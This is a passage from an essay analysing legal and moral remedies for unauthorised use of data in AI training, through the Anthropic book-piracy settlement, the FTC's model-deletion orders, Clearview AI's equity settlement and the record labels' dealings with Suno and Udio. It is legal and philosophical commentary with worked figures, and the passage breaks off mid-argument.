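This difference is worth very little for any one book, though. Suppose a new hardback costs $30 and the author's royalty is 10 per cent. The table shows what the author would receive depending on how Anthropic got the book. The licence figure comes from press reports in November 2024 that HarperCollins was offering some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years.

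| How Anthropic gets the book | What the author receives |
|---|---|
| Borrows it from a library | 0 |
| Buys it second-hand | 0 |
| Buys it new | $3 |
| Licenses it for training on the HarperCollins terms | $2,500 |
| Pirates it and settles, and the publisher takes half | about $1,560 |
| Pirates it and settles, and the author holds all the rights | about $3,130 |

An author who shares the settlement with a publisher gets about 500 times what a new sale would have paid, but the settlement isn't generous compared with a licence. Which comparison is right depends on whether authors are entitled to charge for training. Alsup accepted that a market in training licences might develop, but held that copyright gives authors no right to it. On his view, Anthropic avoided paying for copies of books, and $3,000 is a very high price for a copy. On Goetze's view, Anthropic also used the authors' labour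 without permission, and the settlement may be less than it owed. If that is right, Anthropic also owed a similar fee, which remains unpaid, for the books it bought and scanned.

### The terms of the settlement

The parties signed the settlement on 5 September 2025, with a trial due to start in December. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each before costs. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the owners of those books gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning and training. They kept any claims about what its models write and about anything it did after 25 August 2025. Anthropic received no licence for future training, and it had to destroy the files from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them. According to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*, it did not have to destroy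 scanned copies.

Alsup retired after giving preliminary approval, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She noted in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that people had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 per cent. The authors' lawyers originally asked for $300 million, and she allowed them $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed book.

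The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, updated on 23 November 2026, confirms a first payment of $2,203.56 per book, about 70 per cent of the total, which was expected to go out that week. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the week before and had 30 days from the listing to pay the $450 million it still owed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the second payment will add about $930 per book.

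Whether Anthropic trained Claude on the pirated copies is disputed, and the answer affects what the payment could be for. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, says it did. Anthropic told the court that nothing from Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained language models on parts of both collections, but those could have been models it never released commercially. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover Books3, which was not part of the settlement either. If Anthropic is right, an author could have lost a great deal of work to Claude even though the pirated copy of her book played no direct part in that loss.

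### Why $3,000?

American copyright law lets some owners claim *statutory damages*, an amount within a range fixed by law, without proving any loss. In the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup explained that a jury could have awarded from $200 to $150,000 a book. The low figure applies to someone who reasonably believed the copying was lawful, and the high one to deliberate infringement. The ordinary minimum, which is also the most common award, is $750. For all 482,460 books, the total could have been about $96 million at the low figure, $362 million at the ordinary minimum or $72 billion at the high figure. The authors could also have lost and received nothing.

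With a range this wide, the amount of a settlement depends heavily on the odds of each outcome at trial. Suppose an author expects a 30 per cent chance of losing, a 60 per cent chance of $750 and a 10 per cent chance of $25,000. A trial is then worth $2,950 to her on average, and $3,000 without a trial is a good offer. If the chance of the large award falls to 5 per cent and the chance of losing rises to 35, a trial is worth only $1,700, although Anthropic has done the same thing to her. So we can't infer from the settlement precisely what anyone thought Anthropic owed, but its terms fit some explanations of the payment better than others.

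*Compensation* fits the payment worst. The settlement paid the same amount for every book, whether it was a bestseller or a forgotten monograph. The amount also depended on how many other people claimed, although their claims had no effect on what an author had lost. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, each book would have received about $4,876 if the claims had stopped at the 264,809 made by mid-March. Equal shares can be a practical way to compensate people when measuring each loss would cost too much, but then the average payment should be close to the average loss, and a $3,000 payment is far more than a $3 loss.

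The payment is easier to explain as compensation if part of it was for the claims about training that the owners gave up. Alsup's ruling that training was fair use bound only the three authors who had sued, so the other owners could still have argued the opposite before another judge, and some might have won on Chhabria's theory of market dilution. Those claims could account for some of the payment, but the lawsuit on behalf of all the owners concerned only the piracy, where Alsup thought their case was strong.

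*Disgorgement*, which takes away what the wrongdoer gained, has the advantage that Anthropic clearly gained something. If buying and scanning a used book costs $15, Anthropic initially saved about $7 million on the 482,460 books, though it later spent part of that anyway. It also had the books nearly three years early. During that time, its engineers could study which selections of books produced better models, and they may have applied what they learned to Claude even if the files never went into it. For disgorgement to explain the whole $1.5 billion, this head start would have to account for almost all of it. That is conceivable for a company investors valued at $183 billion in September 2025, but neither side had to prove it.

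The payment looks more than large enough for *deterrence* if we consider only the price of books. A company that saves $15 by pirating a book, but pays $3,000 if caught, loses on average unless the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 200. But a developer in a race may value three years much more than $15. Since $1.5 billion was less than 1 per cent of what investors thought Anthropic was worth, a competitor might conclude that piracy had been a bargain.

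Deterrence also doesn't explain why the victim should get the money, as Weinrib demands. A practical answer is that hardly anyone would sue over a $3 royalty, so the law has to offer authors more if it relies on them to enforce it. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1952 that statutory damages exist to discourage wrongdoing as well as to make up for losses and take away profits.

The remaining possibility is that the payment recognised a *wrong*. This fits the equal shares very well, since Alsup justified them by saying that Anthropic had "pirated works alike", rather than by the authors' losses. But the case never went to trial, so no jury found that Anthropic had wronged anyone. A smaller sum could also have recognised the wrong, just as an apology and a dollar seemed about right for Ripstein's man in the bed.

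A dollar isn't enough here because Anthropic took something that was for sale. If a company could take any book and pay the shop price only when it got caught, it would have no reason to buy books. Owners would in practice lose the power to decide who may copy their work, and could only claim payment afterwards. Protecting that power requires a payment well above the price. So recognition and deterrence together explain the settlement better than either does alone. Recognition explains why the owners get the money and why the shares are equal. Deterrence explains why the sum is so much more than a royalty, though the exact figure came from bargaining.

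However, the settlement covers only a narrow wrong. After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could train on a novel against its author's wishes as long as it first bought a used copy for a few dollars. Imagine two novelists who have each lost $15,000 a year because publishers now use Claude for work the novelists used to do. Anthropic pirated one novelist's book and bought the other's second-hand. The first gets $3,000 and the second gets nothing, although she keeps her legal claims. If only outcomes matter, this difference is hard to defend. It makes sense as corrective justice if piracy was the only wrong. If Goetze is right, Anthropic wronged both novelists by training without permission, and the settlement does little to address that wrong.

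### Authors' objections

Most owners accepted the settlement. Only 350, covering 1,802 books, validly withdrew by the deadline, and the court received 54 objections or comments, a few of them supportive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reported that Alsup had worried earlier that the lawyers would force a deal "down the throat of authors".

The most common complaints were that the payment was too small and the list of books too short. Objectors compared $3,000 with the maximum of $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they were ignoring the risk of getting nothing, and that a higher court might have cut a verdict of many billions. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors thought the payment was small compared with the continuing threat from AI companies.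 That is fair, but the threat comes mostly from what the models can do, and the copyright owners kept their legal claims over what the models write.

Other objectors wanted things that money can't replace. They asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, and one wanted a trial. Martínez-Olguín held that the first three requests went beyond the settlement, and that some people's preference for a trial was no reason to reject the settlement. Destroying the pirated files does little for an author who objects to the training itself, because Anthropic may keep a scanned copy of the same book.

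Many authors were also angry about sharing the payment with their publishers. For most books other than textbooks, the default was an even split if the publisher still held the rights. Writer Beware calculated that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million. If the payment were compensation for lost sales, publishers would have a strong claim to a share, since a publisher usually loses more than the author when someone pirates a new book. The authors' anger makes more sense if the payment was for a wrong done to the writer. But a publisher with an exclusive licence is the legal owner of the right that Anthropic infringed, so Anthropic arguably wronged the publisher too.

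The settlement also treated owners who did nothing as having agreed to it, so they gave up their claims and received no money. About 42,000 of the listed books were still unclaimed in April 2026. The arrangement resembles the opt-out schemes that Newton-Rex criticises in AI training, but here the administrator sent letters or emails that apparently reached at least one possible owner of 99.5 per cent of the books, and a judge reviewed the terms. Martínez-Olguín also made exceptions, such as letting the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel withdraw late because she had suffered a stroke and could not understand the English notice. She refused the same request from an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills whose address had received three notices.

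Esquivel has since joined about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement and are suing Anthropic themselves. They might win much more than $3,000 a book, or nothing.

### The books that didn't count

Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025) says that as many as seven million works at first seemed to qualify. Alsup's seven million were copies, many of them duplicates, so the number of different books left out must be smaller, but probably still very large. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and had to be registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication. It also had to be registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

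These rules excluded many books that Anthropic had pirated in the same way. Several Italian publishers objected without success. One American author complained that her publisher had cost her $4,500 by failing to register three of her books, and would still take half the payment for the two it did register.

The rule follows from the law on statutory damages, which an owner can claim only if the book was registered in time. If it wasn't, perhaps because the publisher forgot to send the form, she can claim only her actual loss and the infringer's profits from the copying. So for these books, American law applies something close to the sceptic's first premise, but also lets the owner claim those profits. The owner of a book registered in time can claim at least $200 without showing any loss or gain.

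This is hard to defend on the ground that a public register helps people find out whom to ask for permission. That would be a good reason to go easy on someone who had searched the register and found nothing, but Anthropic knew that it was downloading pirated books, and it didn't ask the registered owners either.

A better defence of leaving out unregistered books is that registration makes ownership easier to prove. A certificate obtained within five years of publication counts as evidence of who owns a book, which allowed one case to cover nearly half a million books. This justifies leaving the other books out of that case, but it doesn't show that their owners were wronged any less, just as a shoplifter owes no less to the shops that lost their receipts.

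Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement had taken nothing from the excluded owners, because they could still sue on their own. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that some people outside the settlement were already suing. But the owner of an unregistered book would have to prove either a loss of perhaps $3 or the share of Anthropic's profits that came from one pirated file, and could hardly afford a lawyer to do so.

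Someone who thinks redress is only for losses can accept this result, since going without $3 does a person little harm. But on that view, the owners of the 440,490 claimed books received about a thousand times too much. If Anthropic owed those owners $3,000 because it pirated their books, it owed the others about the same. I can't see a moral account on which both groups got what Anthropic owed them.

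Authors may have a better claim against a publisher that promised to register their books and didn't. Their loss is easy to measure, because an author who split the payment evenly with the publisher would have received about $1,560 for a registered book. The Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to make up what its authors missed.

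## Two face recognition companies: deleting the models or sharing the profits

Some of the writers who objected to the Anthropic settlement wanted the company to delete its models. A US agency had already imposed that remedy in 2021 on Everalbum, which had built face recognition models from its customers' photographs without properly asking them. Everalbum had to destroy the models and many of the photographs. Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the web, agreed to a deal in which it would keep its technology and give the people in the photographs a share of the company's value.

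### Two uses of a photograph

A face recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers. The developer trains it on pictures of many people, adjusting its weights until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Real lists are much longer, but suppose each had only two numbers, and your wedding photograph gives (0.2, 0.9), a face on a shop's security camera gives (0.3, 0.8) and a stranger's face gives (0.9, 0.1). Your list is 0.14 away from the list for the face on camera and 1.06 away from the stranger's, so the camera probably filmed you.

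A company can use your wedding photograph to train a face recognition model or to add you to a database that people can search. Training on the photograph makes the model very slightly better at comparing faces in general, and retraining without it would hardly change how well the model recognises you. The database stores numbers describing your face, with a link to the web page where the company found the photograph, so anyone who searches it with another picture of you may find out who you are. Deleting your entry protects you from those searches. The Everalbum dispute was mainly about training, and the Clearview dispute is mainly about the database.

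### What Everalbum did

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored and organised people's photos and videos. In 2017 the company added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and let users label their friends. In 2018 it began telling users on its help pages that the app wouldn't apply face recognition unless they switched it on. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, only users in three states and the European Union had this choice. Everywhere else the feature came on automatically, and nobody could turn it off. The company also promised users that it would delete their pictures if they closed their accounts, but it kept the pictures indefinitely.

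Meanwhile, Everalbum was using pictures that customers had uploaded for safekeeping to develop face recognition services. Millar and Marshall, two lawyers who summarised the complaint, write that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined these pictures with millions of photographs from public sources. It sold the services to other businesses, first as Ever AI and later as Paravision, according to JOLT Digest.

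Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to get users' express consent before applying face recognition to their pictures. It also had to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, the face data of people who hadn't consented, and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the improperly obtained data, according to a law firm's article that quotes the order (Mintz, 2024). The company had 90 days to comply, and users received no money under the order.

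Deleting only the pictures would have let Everalbum keep most of what it had gained, because a trained model still works without them. Rohit Chopra, one of the commissioners, called the order a "course correction", JD Supra reports. In an earlier case over children's data, Google and YouTube had paid a penalty but kept the technology they had developed. Lawyers often call the new remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. The name is slightly odd because nobody received Everalbum's models, whereas Lee's estate received Edwards's profits from the cave.

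### If a rival sells the same thing the next day

Everalbum itself sold something close to a rival to the models it had to delete. It closed the app in September 2020, but according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*, it was still selling face recognition as Paravision when it settled the following January. Paravision said its latest model, also released in September 2020, used no data from Ever users. If so, its customers may not have noticed the deletion.

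On the injury-based model, it is hard to see why the company owed users even this much. The users still had their pictures, and few could have sold the right to train on a family album for more than a few cents. The company's models didn't make users much easier to identify either, since a model trained on other people's faces would recognise them about as well.

The wrong-based model explains the order much better, and on this view the rival hardly matters, just as a thief has to return your bicycle even if he can buy an identical one that afternoon. Everalbum had used people's pictures for a purpose they hadn't agreed to, and it would have kept profiting from that use for as long as it sold the models. Destroying the models is one version of Gardner's next best thing. It can't undo two years of use, and it does little about the deception, for which an apology would seem more fitting.

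Deleting a model is closer to taking away a gain than to returning what was taken, because running a trained model doesn't use anybody's picture. One could object that the wrong therefore ended when training did, and that destroying the model only punishes the company. But if Everalbum had stolen the computers it trained on, few people would let it keep the profits merely because it had since returned the computers.

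Someone who cares only about outcomes would ask whether deletion discourages other companies. By itself it may be a weak deterrent. Suppose training a model costs 2 million, and getting suitable pictures with permission costs another 3 million. An honest company spends 5 million. One that takes the pictures spends 2 million if it isn't caught, and 7 million if it is caught and has to start again with permission. Taking the pictures is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 60 per cent. Lost sales during the rebuilding would make deletion a stronger deterrent, but a company that has already prepared a replacement avoids most of those losses.

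Deletion can also destroy far more than the company took. Under a rule that covers models developed even "in part" from improper data, a thousand improperly obtained pictures could require the deletion of a model trained on ten million. If hospitals used that model to identify unconscious patients, much of the harm would fall on the patients. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws, dealt with a similar problem. If somebody built a stolen beam into a house, the beam's owner couldn't have the house pulled down, but could claim twice the beam's value.

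A similar rule for AI would let a company keep a useful model if it paid well above the price of permission. This seems sensible when many people depend on the model and each contributor's interest is mainly financial, though a company could create that dependence and use it as an excuse, as happens in disputes over land. The rule works less well for someone who would have refused at any price. It also gives little reason to keep a model that customers could replace the next day, because the public would lose almost nothing if it were deleted. When a rival exists, deletion protects people less, but there is also much less reason to object to it.

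### Whether the agency still uses the remedy

The FTC first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. After Everalbum, it used the remedy against WW International (2022), which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app, and against Ring (2023), whose staff had watched customers' home videos. In late 2023 it made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete face recognition models after the chain's system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy* quotes an FTC official who described the remedy as important to the agency's plans for AI.

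The agency has since become more reluctant. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. According to Mondaq, it decided that the order unjustifiably burdened innovation. The order had banned a service and hadn't required the deletion of a model, but a similar objection could be made to deletion. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people saw deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". According to Law360, he added that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The same day, the agency announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

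Meador's condition is reasonable if the problem is future harm to consumers. But if part of the problem is that a company keeps something it had no right to make, deleting it solves that part, whatever competitors do.

Companies seldom had to withdraw products even before this change. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public database and found that 4 per cent led to the end of a product or feature, and that compensation was mentioned in 6 per cent. These figures are rough because a language model sorted most of the incidents and the database relies largely on news reports.

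### Clearview's offer

Clearview, founded in 2017, copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and charged customers to search them by face. Searching with a stranger's picture can bring up her other photographs with links to their sources, which may reveal her name, friends, politics or religion. By October 2021 its database held about ten billion images. After The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, people sued in several states, and a federal court in Chicago took charge of eleven of the cases.

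The strongest claims came from Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before collecting this kind of data. A successful claimant gets at least $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and does not have to prove a loss. A federal appeals court has ruled that these damages count per person, not per scan, even in older cases (McGuireWoods, 2026). Still, if only a million Illinois residents had valid claims for $1,000 each, Clearview would owe $1 billion, but the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024.

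Under the settlement approved in March 2025 by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Clearview would pay the class, meaning everyone covered by the lawsuit, the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company. At the January 2024 valuation of $225 million, that stake was worth $51.75 million. Clearview would pay this only if it listed on the stock market, merged or sold its business. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's right to an investor, or demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the approval, provided he did so by 30 September 2027. If revenue were $20 million a year for two and a half years, the class would get $8.5 million, about a sixth of the $51.75 million.

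The lawyers would take 39.1 per cent. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the rest, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would receive five, and anyone else would receive one. The court expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The table is based on 20,000 claims from Illinois, 40,000 from the other three states and 40,000 from the rest of the country. It leaves out small extra payments and any dilution of the stake by new investors.

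| If Clearview is worth | $50 million | $225 million | $450 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois resident | $159 | $716 | $1,433 |
| California, New York or Virginia resident | $80 | $358 | $716 |
| Resident of another state | $16 | $72 | $143 |
| Lawyers | $4.5 million | $20.2 million | $40.5 million |

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that class members might receive nothing, that the lawyers' share was too high and that the deal did nothing to protect privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that, on appeal, a coalition of states asked for an order against using class members' faces or, failing that, a way for them all to opt out. However, the states had told the trial court that they didn't want to stop the police from using the database.

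On 13 July, the federal appeals court in Chicago cancelled the approval of the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) because nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. All eight of the original representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, each from a state whose residents would get five or ten shares. The parties now have to negotiate a new deal or continue the lawsuit. A new deal could be similar, because the judges saw no inherent problem with paying victims through a stake or with leaving the business unrestricted.

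Clearview faces other cases too. Biometric Update reports that a trial in California is due to begin on 1 March 2027. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's October 2026 case before the English Court of Appeal, over a fine that would go to the state and not to the people in the photographs.

### Being paid by the business one objects to

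The main moral objection to the stake is that the deal in effect made class members endorse the activity they had called unlawful. Public Citizen, which represented the two objectors who appealed, made this argument in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) raises a similar concern about turning injured people into shareholders. The table shows the conflict between protecting class members' privacy and paying them. If a court stopped Clearview from searching the faces of people who hadn't consented, and its value fell to $50 million, every payment would fall by more than three quarters.

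The conflict is probably weak for most class members, since few people would welcome more surveillance for an extra $72. It is much stronger for the lawyers, who would lose almost $16 million if the value fell to $50 million. The settlement master would also have a duty to get the class as much money as he prudently could, but nobody in the arrangement would have a duty to protect the class's privacy.

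Clearview's defence was that it couldn't pay cash. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, examined its finances and concluded that it couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. Lenders with a claim on its technology would be paid first in a bankruptcy, so the class might win at trial and still receive almost nothing. This is a good reason to accept a stake instead of cash, but not to leave the faces in the database. Clearview could delete the faces cheaply even if it couldn't pay a judgment, but that would also destroy the source of the class's money.

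Suppose the man who secretly rented your bedroom to tourists at 100 a night has spent all his money, and offers you 23 out of every 100 he earns by renting it out in future. You might accept, but you would then be renting him the room, and he would still owe you for the earlier nights. Most people would want him to stop before they discussed money.

Clearview can reply that its present business is lawful. In 2022, to settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it accepted a permanent ban on giving private companies access to its database, except as the Illinois law allows. The appeals judges noted that the objectors hadn't identified any statute that the present business clearly violated, and considered the remaining privacy claims speculative. If Clearview now wrongs nobody, its victims are like a burgled family who accept a share in the burglar's new bakery. But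 if searching people's faces without their permission still wrongs them, the victims' stake in the company would pay for past wrongs with money from new ones. The judges could leave the question of whether these searches are wrong to legislatures, but whether the stake is a morally adequate remedy depends on the answer.

One objector, Lee, told the court that she didn't care if Clearview went bankrupt. She wanted the conduct to stop, not "a tiny fraction of the profits from it". Bankruptcy might not have helped her, because the lenders could have sold the technology, and perhaps the database, to somebody else, so she needed an order to delete the faces.

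On the injury-based model, the stake is poor compensation. Most people in the database have lost no money, while a few may have lost a great deal, such as someone the police arrested after a false match. The payments depend on where people lived, so a wrongly arrested man in Ohio would get one share, while someone in Illinois nobody had ever searched for would get ten. The wrong-based model doesn't support these differences either. If scraping a face without consent is a wrong, it is the same wrong in Ohio as in Illinois, and only state law explains the tenfold gap.

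On an outcome-based view, it matters little who owns 23 per cent of Clearview. Even 125,000 claimants would be fewer than one in 2,000 American adults. The effects of the searches matter much more, and they are mixed. The trial judge noted that face recognition helps to solve crimes and clear innocent people, but also cited evidence that it misidentifies black people more often than white people. By that measure, the ACLU's limits on who could search the database probably did more good than the stake would have, though the class received no money from them.

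### Control over one's face

Deletion served Ever's users' interest in deciding how their pictures were used, but it did little for their anonymity, since other models could still recognise them. Deletion would serve both interests for the people in Clearview's database, but the settlement didn't offer it. The stake would have served their interest in sharing the money made from their faces, and perhaps an interest in having the company acknowledge them.

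A share in the company would not have given the victims control over their photographs. The class was to receive money, and the settlement master could inspect the accounts and interview the managers, but having a share did not entitle anyone to withdraw a photograph. Even with voting rights, the class could not have outvoted the other owners with its 23 per cent, and a woman who wanted her face removed might have found that most of her fellow victims preferred a larger payment. Each person has to be able to control the use of her own face without needing the others to agree.

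Clearview's opt-out scheme comes closer. The ACLU settlement created it for Illinois, and by 2025 the company had extended it to eleven other states with privacy laws. An Illinois resident can ask Clearview to block results that show her and to stop collecting pictures of her, but she has to upload a photograph of her face to do so. She also has to have heard of Clearview, which never told her that it had her picture. People in the other 38 states don't have this option.

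Requiring Clearview to ask first would restore much more control, but it would probably end the business, because a database of volunteers would be of little use for identifying a suspect who hadn't volunteered. Paravision could replace Ever users' pictures with other people's and still sell a similar product, because a model can learn to compare faces from pictures of almost anyone who agrees. The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is therefore good for Everalbum but weak for Clearview. Other face search engines, such as PimEyes, also search pictures of people who never agreed, and Clearview isn't excused because a rival would have committed the same wrong.

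## Record companies and music generators: licences signed after the training

Under Clearview's settlement, people would have received money without being asked whether they agreed to stay in its database. The big record companies had more power over Suno and Udio, whose AI models make songs from written descriptions. They sued both, and two of the record companies later licensed recordings to companies they had sued. These licences raise the question of whether permission given after training can make up for not having it before.

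### From lawsuits to licences

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, accusing both companies of copying huge numbers of recordings for training. Crowell's *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024) calls this the first case of its kind about music. A Suno founder had said only that the company trained on a "mix of proprietary and public data". In September 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reported that Suno had conceded in court that its training data included audio from YouTube.

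By then, some of the record companies had made peace:

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

The companies haven't disclosed what they paid for past training. *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal* notes that the financial terms of that settlement are secret. But the musicians' union infers from the record companies' public statements that the settlements with Suno and Udio include compensation for the earlier copying.

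Warner also got Suno to change its product. According to their joint announcement, *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, reproduced on Barchart, Suno would release licensed models in 2026 and then withdraw the old ones. It would also stop free users from downloading songs and limit how many paying users could download. Suno released the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and said it was retiring the old ones. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) that the company trained v6 from scratch without any data from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which of its music to hand over, and the rights holders decide how to divide their share of Suno's revenue.

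Artists have a more limited choice. Particle News' *Warner Music settles Suno lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for AI music* says that Warner's artists and songwriters can decide whether Suno may use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. Suno plans to build products around the artists who agree and to pay them, but Suno had no structure for these payments when v6 came out, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

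The remaining lawsuits have grown. Universal and Sony first listed 560 recordings as examples of Suno's copying. After seeing Suno's training data, they tried to add 61,026 works, but the judge suggested a separate case. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels filed one in September over 60,202 recordings. Sony has sued Udio a second time, over 30,000 songs. In the first Suno case, the deadline for gathering evidence was 30 September, and Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026) says that both sides were then expected to ask for a ruling on fair use. Suno has already lost in Munich to GEMA, which represents songwriters and publishers. According to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on six well-known works.

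### What a later signature can change

If a neighbour took your car for the weekend without asking and you found out on Monday, you could respond in at least four ways.

You could give him *permission for future use* by telling him he may take the car next weekend, but that wouldn't cover the trip he has already taken. You could grant a *release* for that trip, perhaps by accepting 100 and agreeing to make no further claim. You could also *forgive* him, by ceasing to hold the trip against him. You can grant a release or forgive him without doing the other.

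*Ratification* goes further, because it means adopting a past act as if you had authorised it. If your assistant orders a desk in your name without authority and you decide to keep it, the law generally treats the order as authorised from the start. But your assistant was acting on your behalf. Your neighbour wasn't, and Suno wasn't acting on Warner's behalf when it trained its first models.

| Response | Can a licence contain it? | Who can give it? |
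|---|---|---|
| Permission for future use | Yes | Whoever controls the right in question |
| Release of a past claim | Yes | Whoever holds the claim |
| Forgiveness | No, though it may follow | The person wronged |
| Ratification | Only as an agreement to treat past use as licensed | The rights holder, for its own rights |

The musicians' union alleges that the record companies licensed training "on both a retroactive and prospective basis". A retroactive licence comes closest to ratification here. Between Warner and Suno, it might work much like a release in practice, but the difference matters when someone else also has a claim. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), a woman who said she had co-written two songs sued over their use on a Mary J. Blige album. Her co-writer then transferred his rights to one of the people she was suing and backdated the transfer. A federal appeals court in New York held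 that the backdated transfer could not defeat her claim.

Morally, it is hard to see how a signature in 2025 could change whether Suno had permission in 2023. The best case for later consent comes from writing on paternalism. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting on the child's later approval, which he called "future-oriented consent". That may justify making a small child go to the dentist, because the child can't yet decide well, but Warner was able to decide well in 2023. The act itself can also produce later approval. A guitarist who has lost studio work to Suno may come to depend on its payments and then be glad that it exists.

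A licence can therefore settle what Suno owes Warner, but it does not make the original training right. Suno also cannot use Warner's agreement to show that it did Universal no wrong.

### Who can sign for a song

A single recording may involve a songwriter, a singer, a session drummer, a publisher and a record company. The record company usually controls the recording, so it can license the recording and release its own claims. It can't necessarily license the others' rights or release their claims. Round Hill, a music publisher, sued Suno in August 2026 and said its damages could exceed $1 billion. Two weeks later, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of using their names and likenesses without consent.

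The American Federation of Musicians, which represents session musicians, is suing Warner and Universal. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) relies on a collective agreement that covers recordings made since January 1954. A record company that uses one of these recordings for a purpose outside the agreement generally has to pay the musicians as if they had made the recording for that purpose. It must also tell the union which recordings it is using. The union says that Warner and Universal licensed its members' work to AI companies without doing either.

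A victory would bring the musicians money and information, but the clause as the union describes it gives them no power to refuse. Whether they also have a moral complaint depends on what they agreed to when they made the recordings. The record companies could say that a drummer who took a fee in 1975 left all later decisions to them, even about technology nobody had imagined. That seems reasonable for compact discs and streaming, which still sell his playing to listeners, but less convincing for a machine that can play instead of him. The union's agreements have contained some version of the clause since the 1940s, which suggests that neither side thought a session fee covered every future use.

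If Goetze is right about consent, Suno may therefore still owe the drummer something despite Warner's release. Warner is even less able to forgive Suno on the drummer's behalf. Although a company can forgive a debt, this kind of forgiveness requires the drummer to stop being angry, which Warner can't do for them.

### Would they have agreed if asked?

Warner eventually licensed Suno on condition that Suno withdraw its existing models and restrict downloads. A defender of Suno might cite this as evidence that Warner would have agreed at the start, but it shows at most that Warner would have agreed to something different from what Suno did. Universal licensed Udio, which keeps generated songs on its own platform, but has not licensed Suno, which resists that restriction.

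UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) quotes an early investor in Suno, who told *Rolling Stone* that he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with deals with record companies. He thought it needed to make the product "without the constraints". It is difficult to argue both that the owners would have agreed to license their recordings and that Suno had to avoid their conditions.

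Creators generally want developers to ask before using their work. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) describes a British government consultation on copyright and AI that drew 11,514 responses. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that replied through its website, 88 per cent wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case. Only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred plan, which would let companies use work unless its owner opted out. People who reply to a consultation are probably more worried than most, and many who want to be asked might still happily sell a licence.

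Even if someone would have agreed, a right leaves the decision with her, as Lambrecht argues in the case of the unconscious patient. The argument he is answering runs in three steps:

1. A person had a strong reason to waive a right.
2. So she would have waived it.
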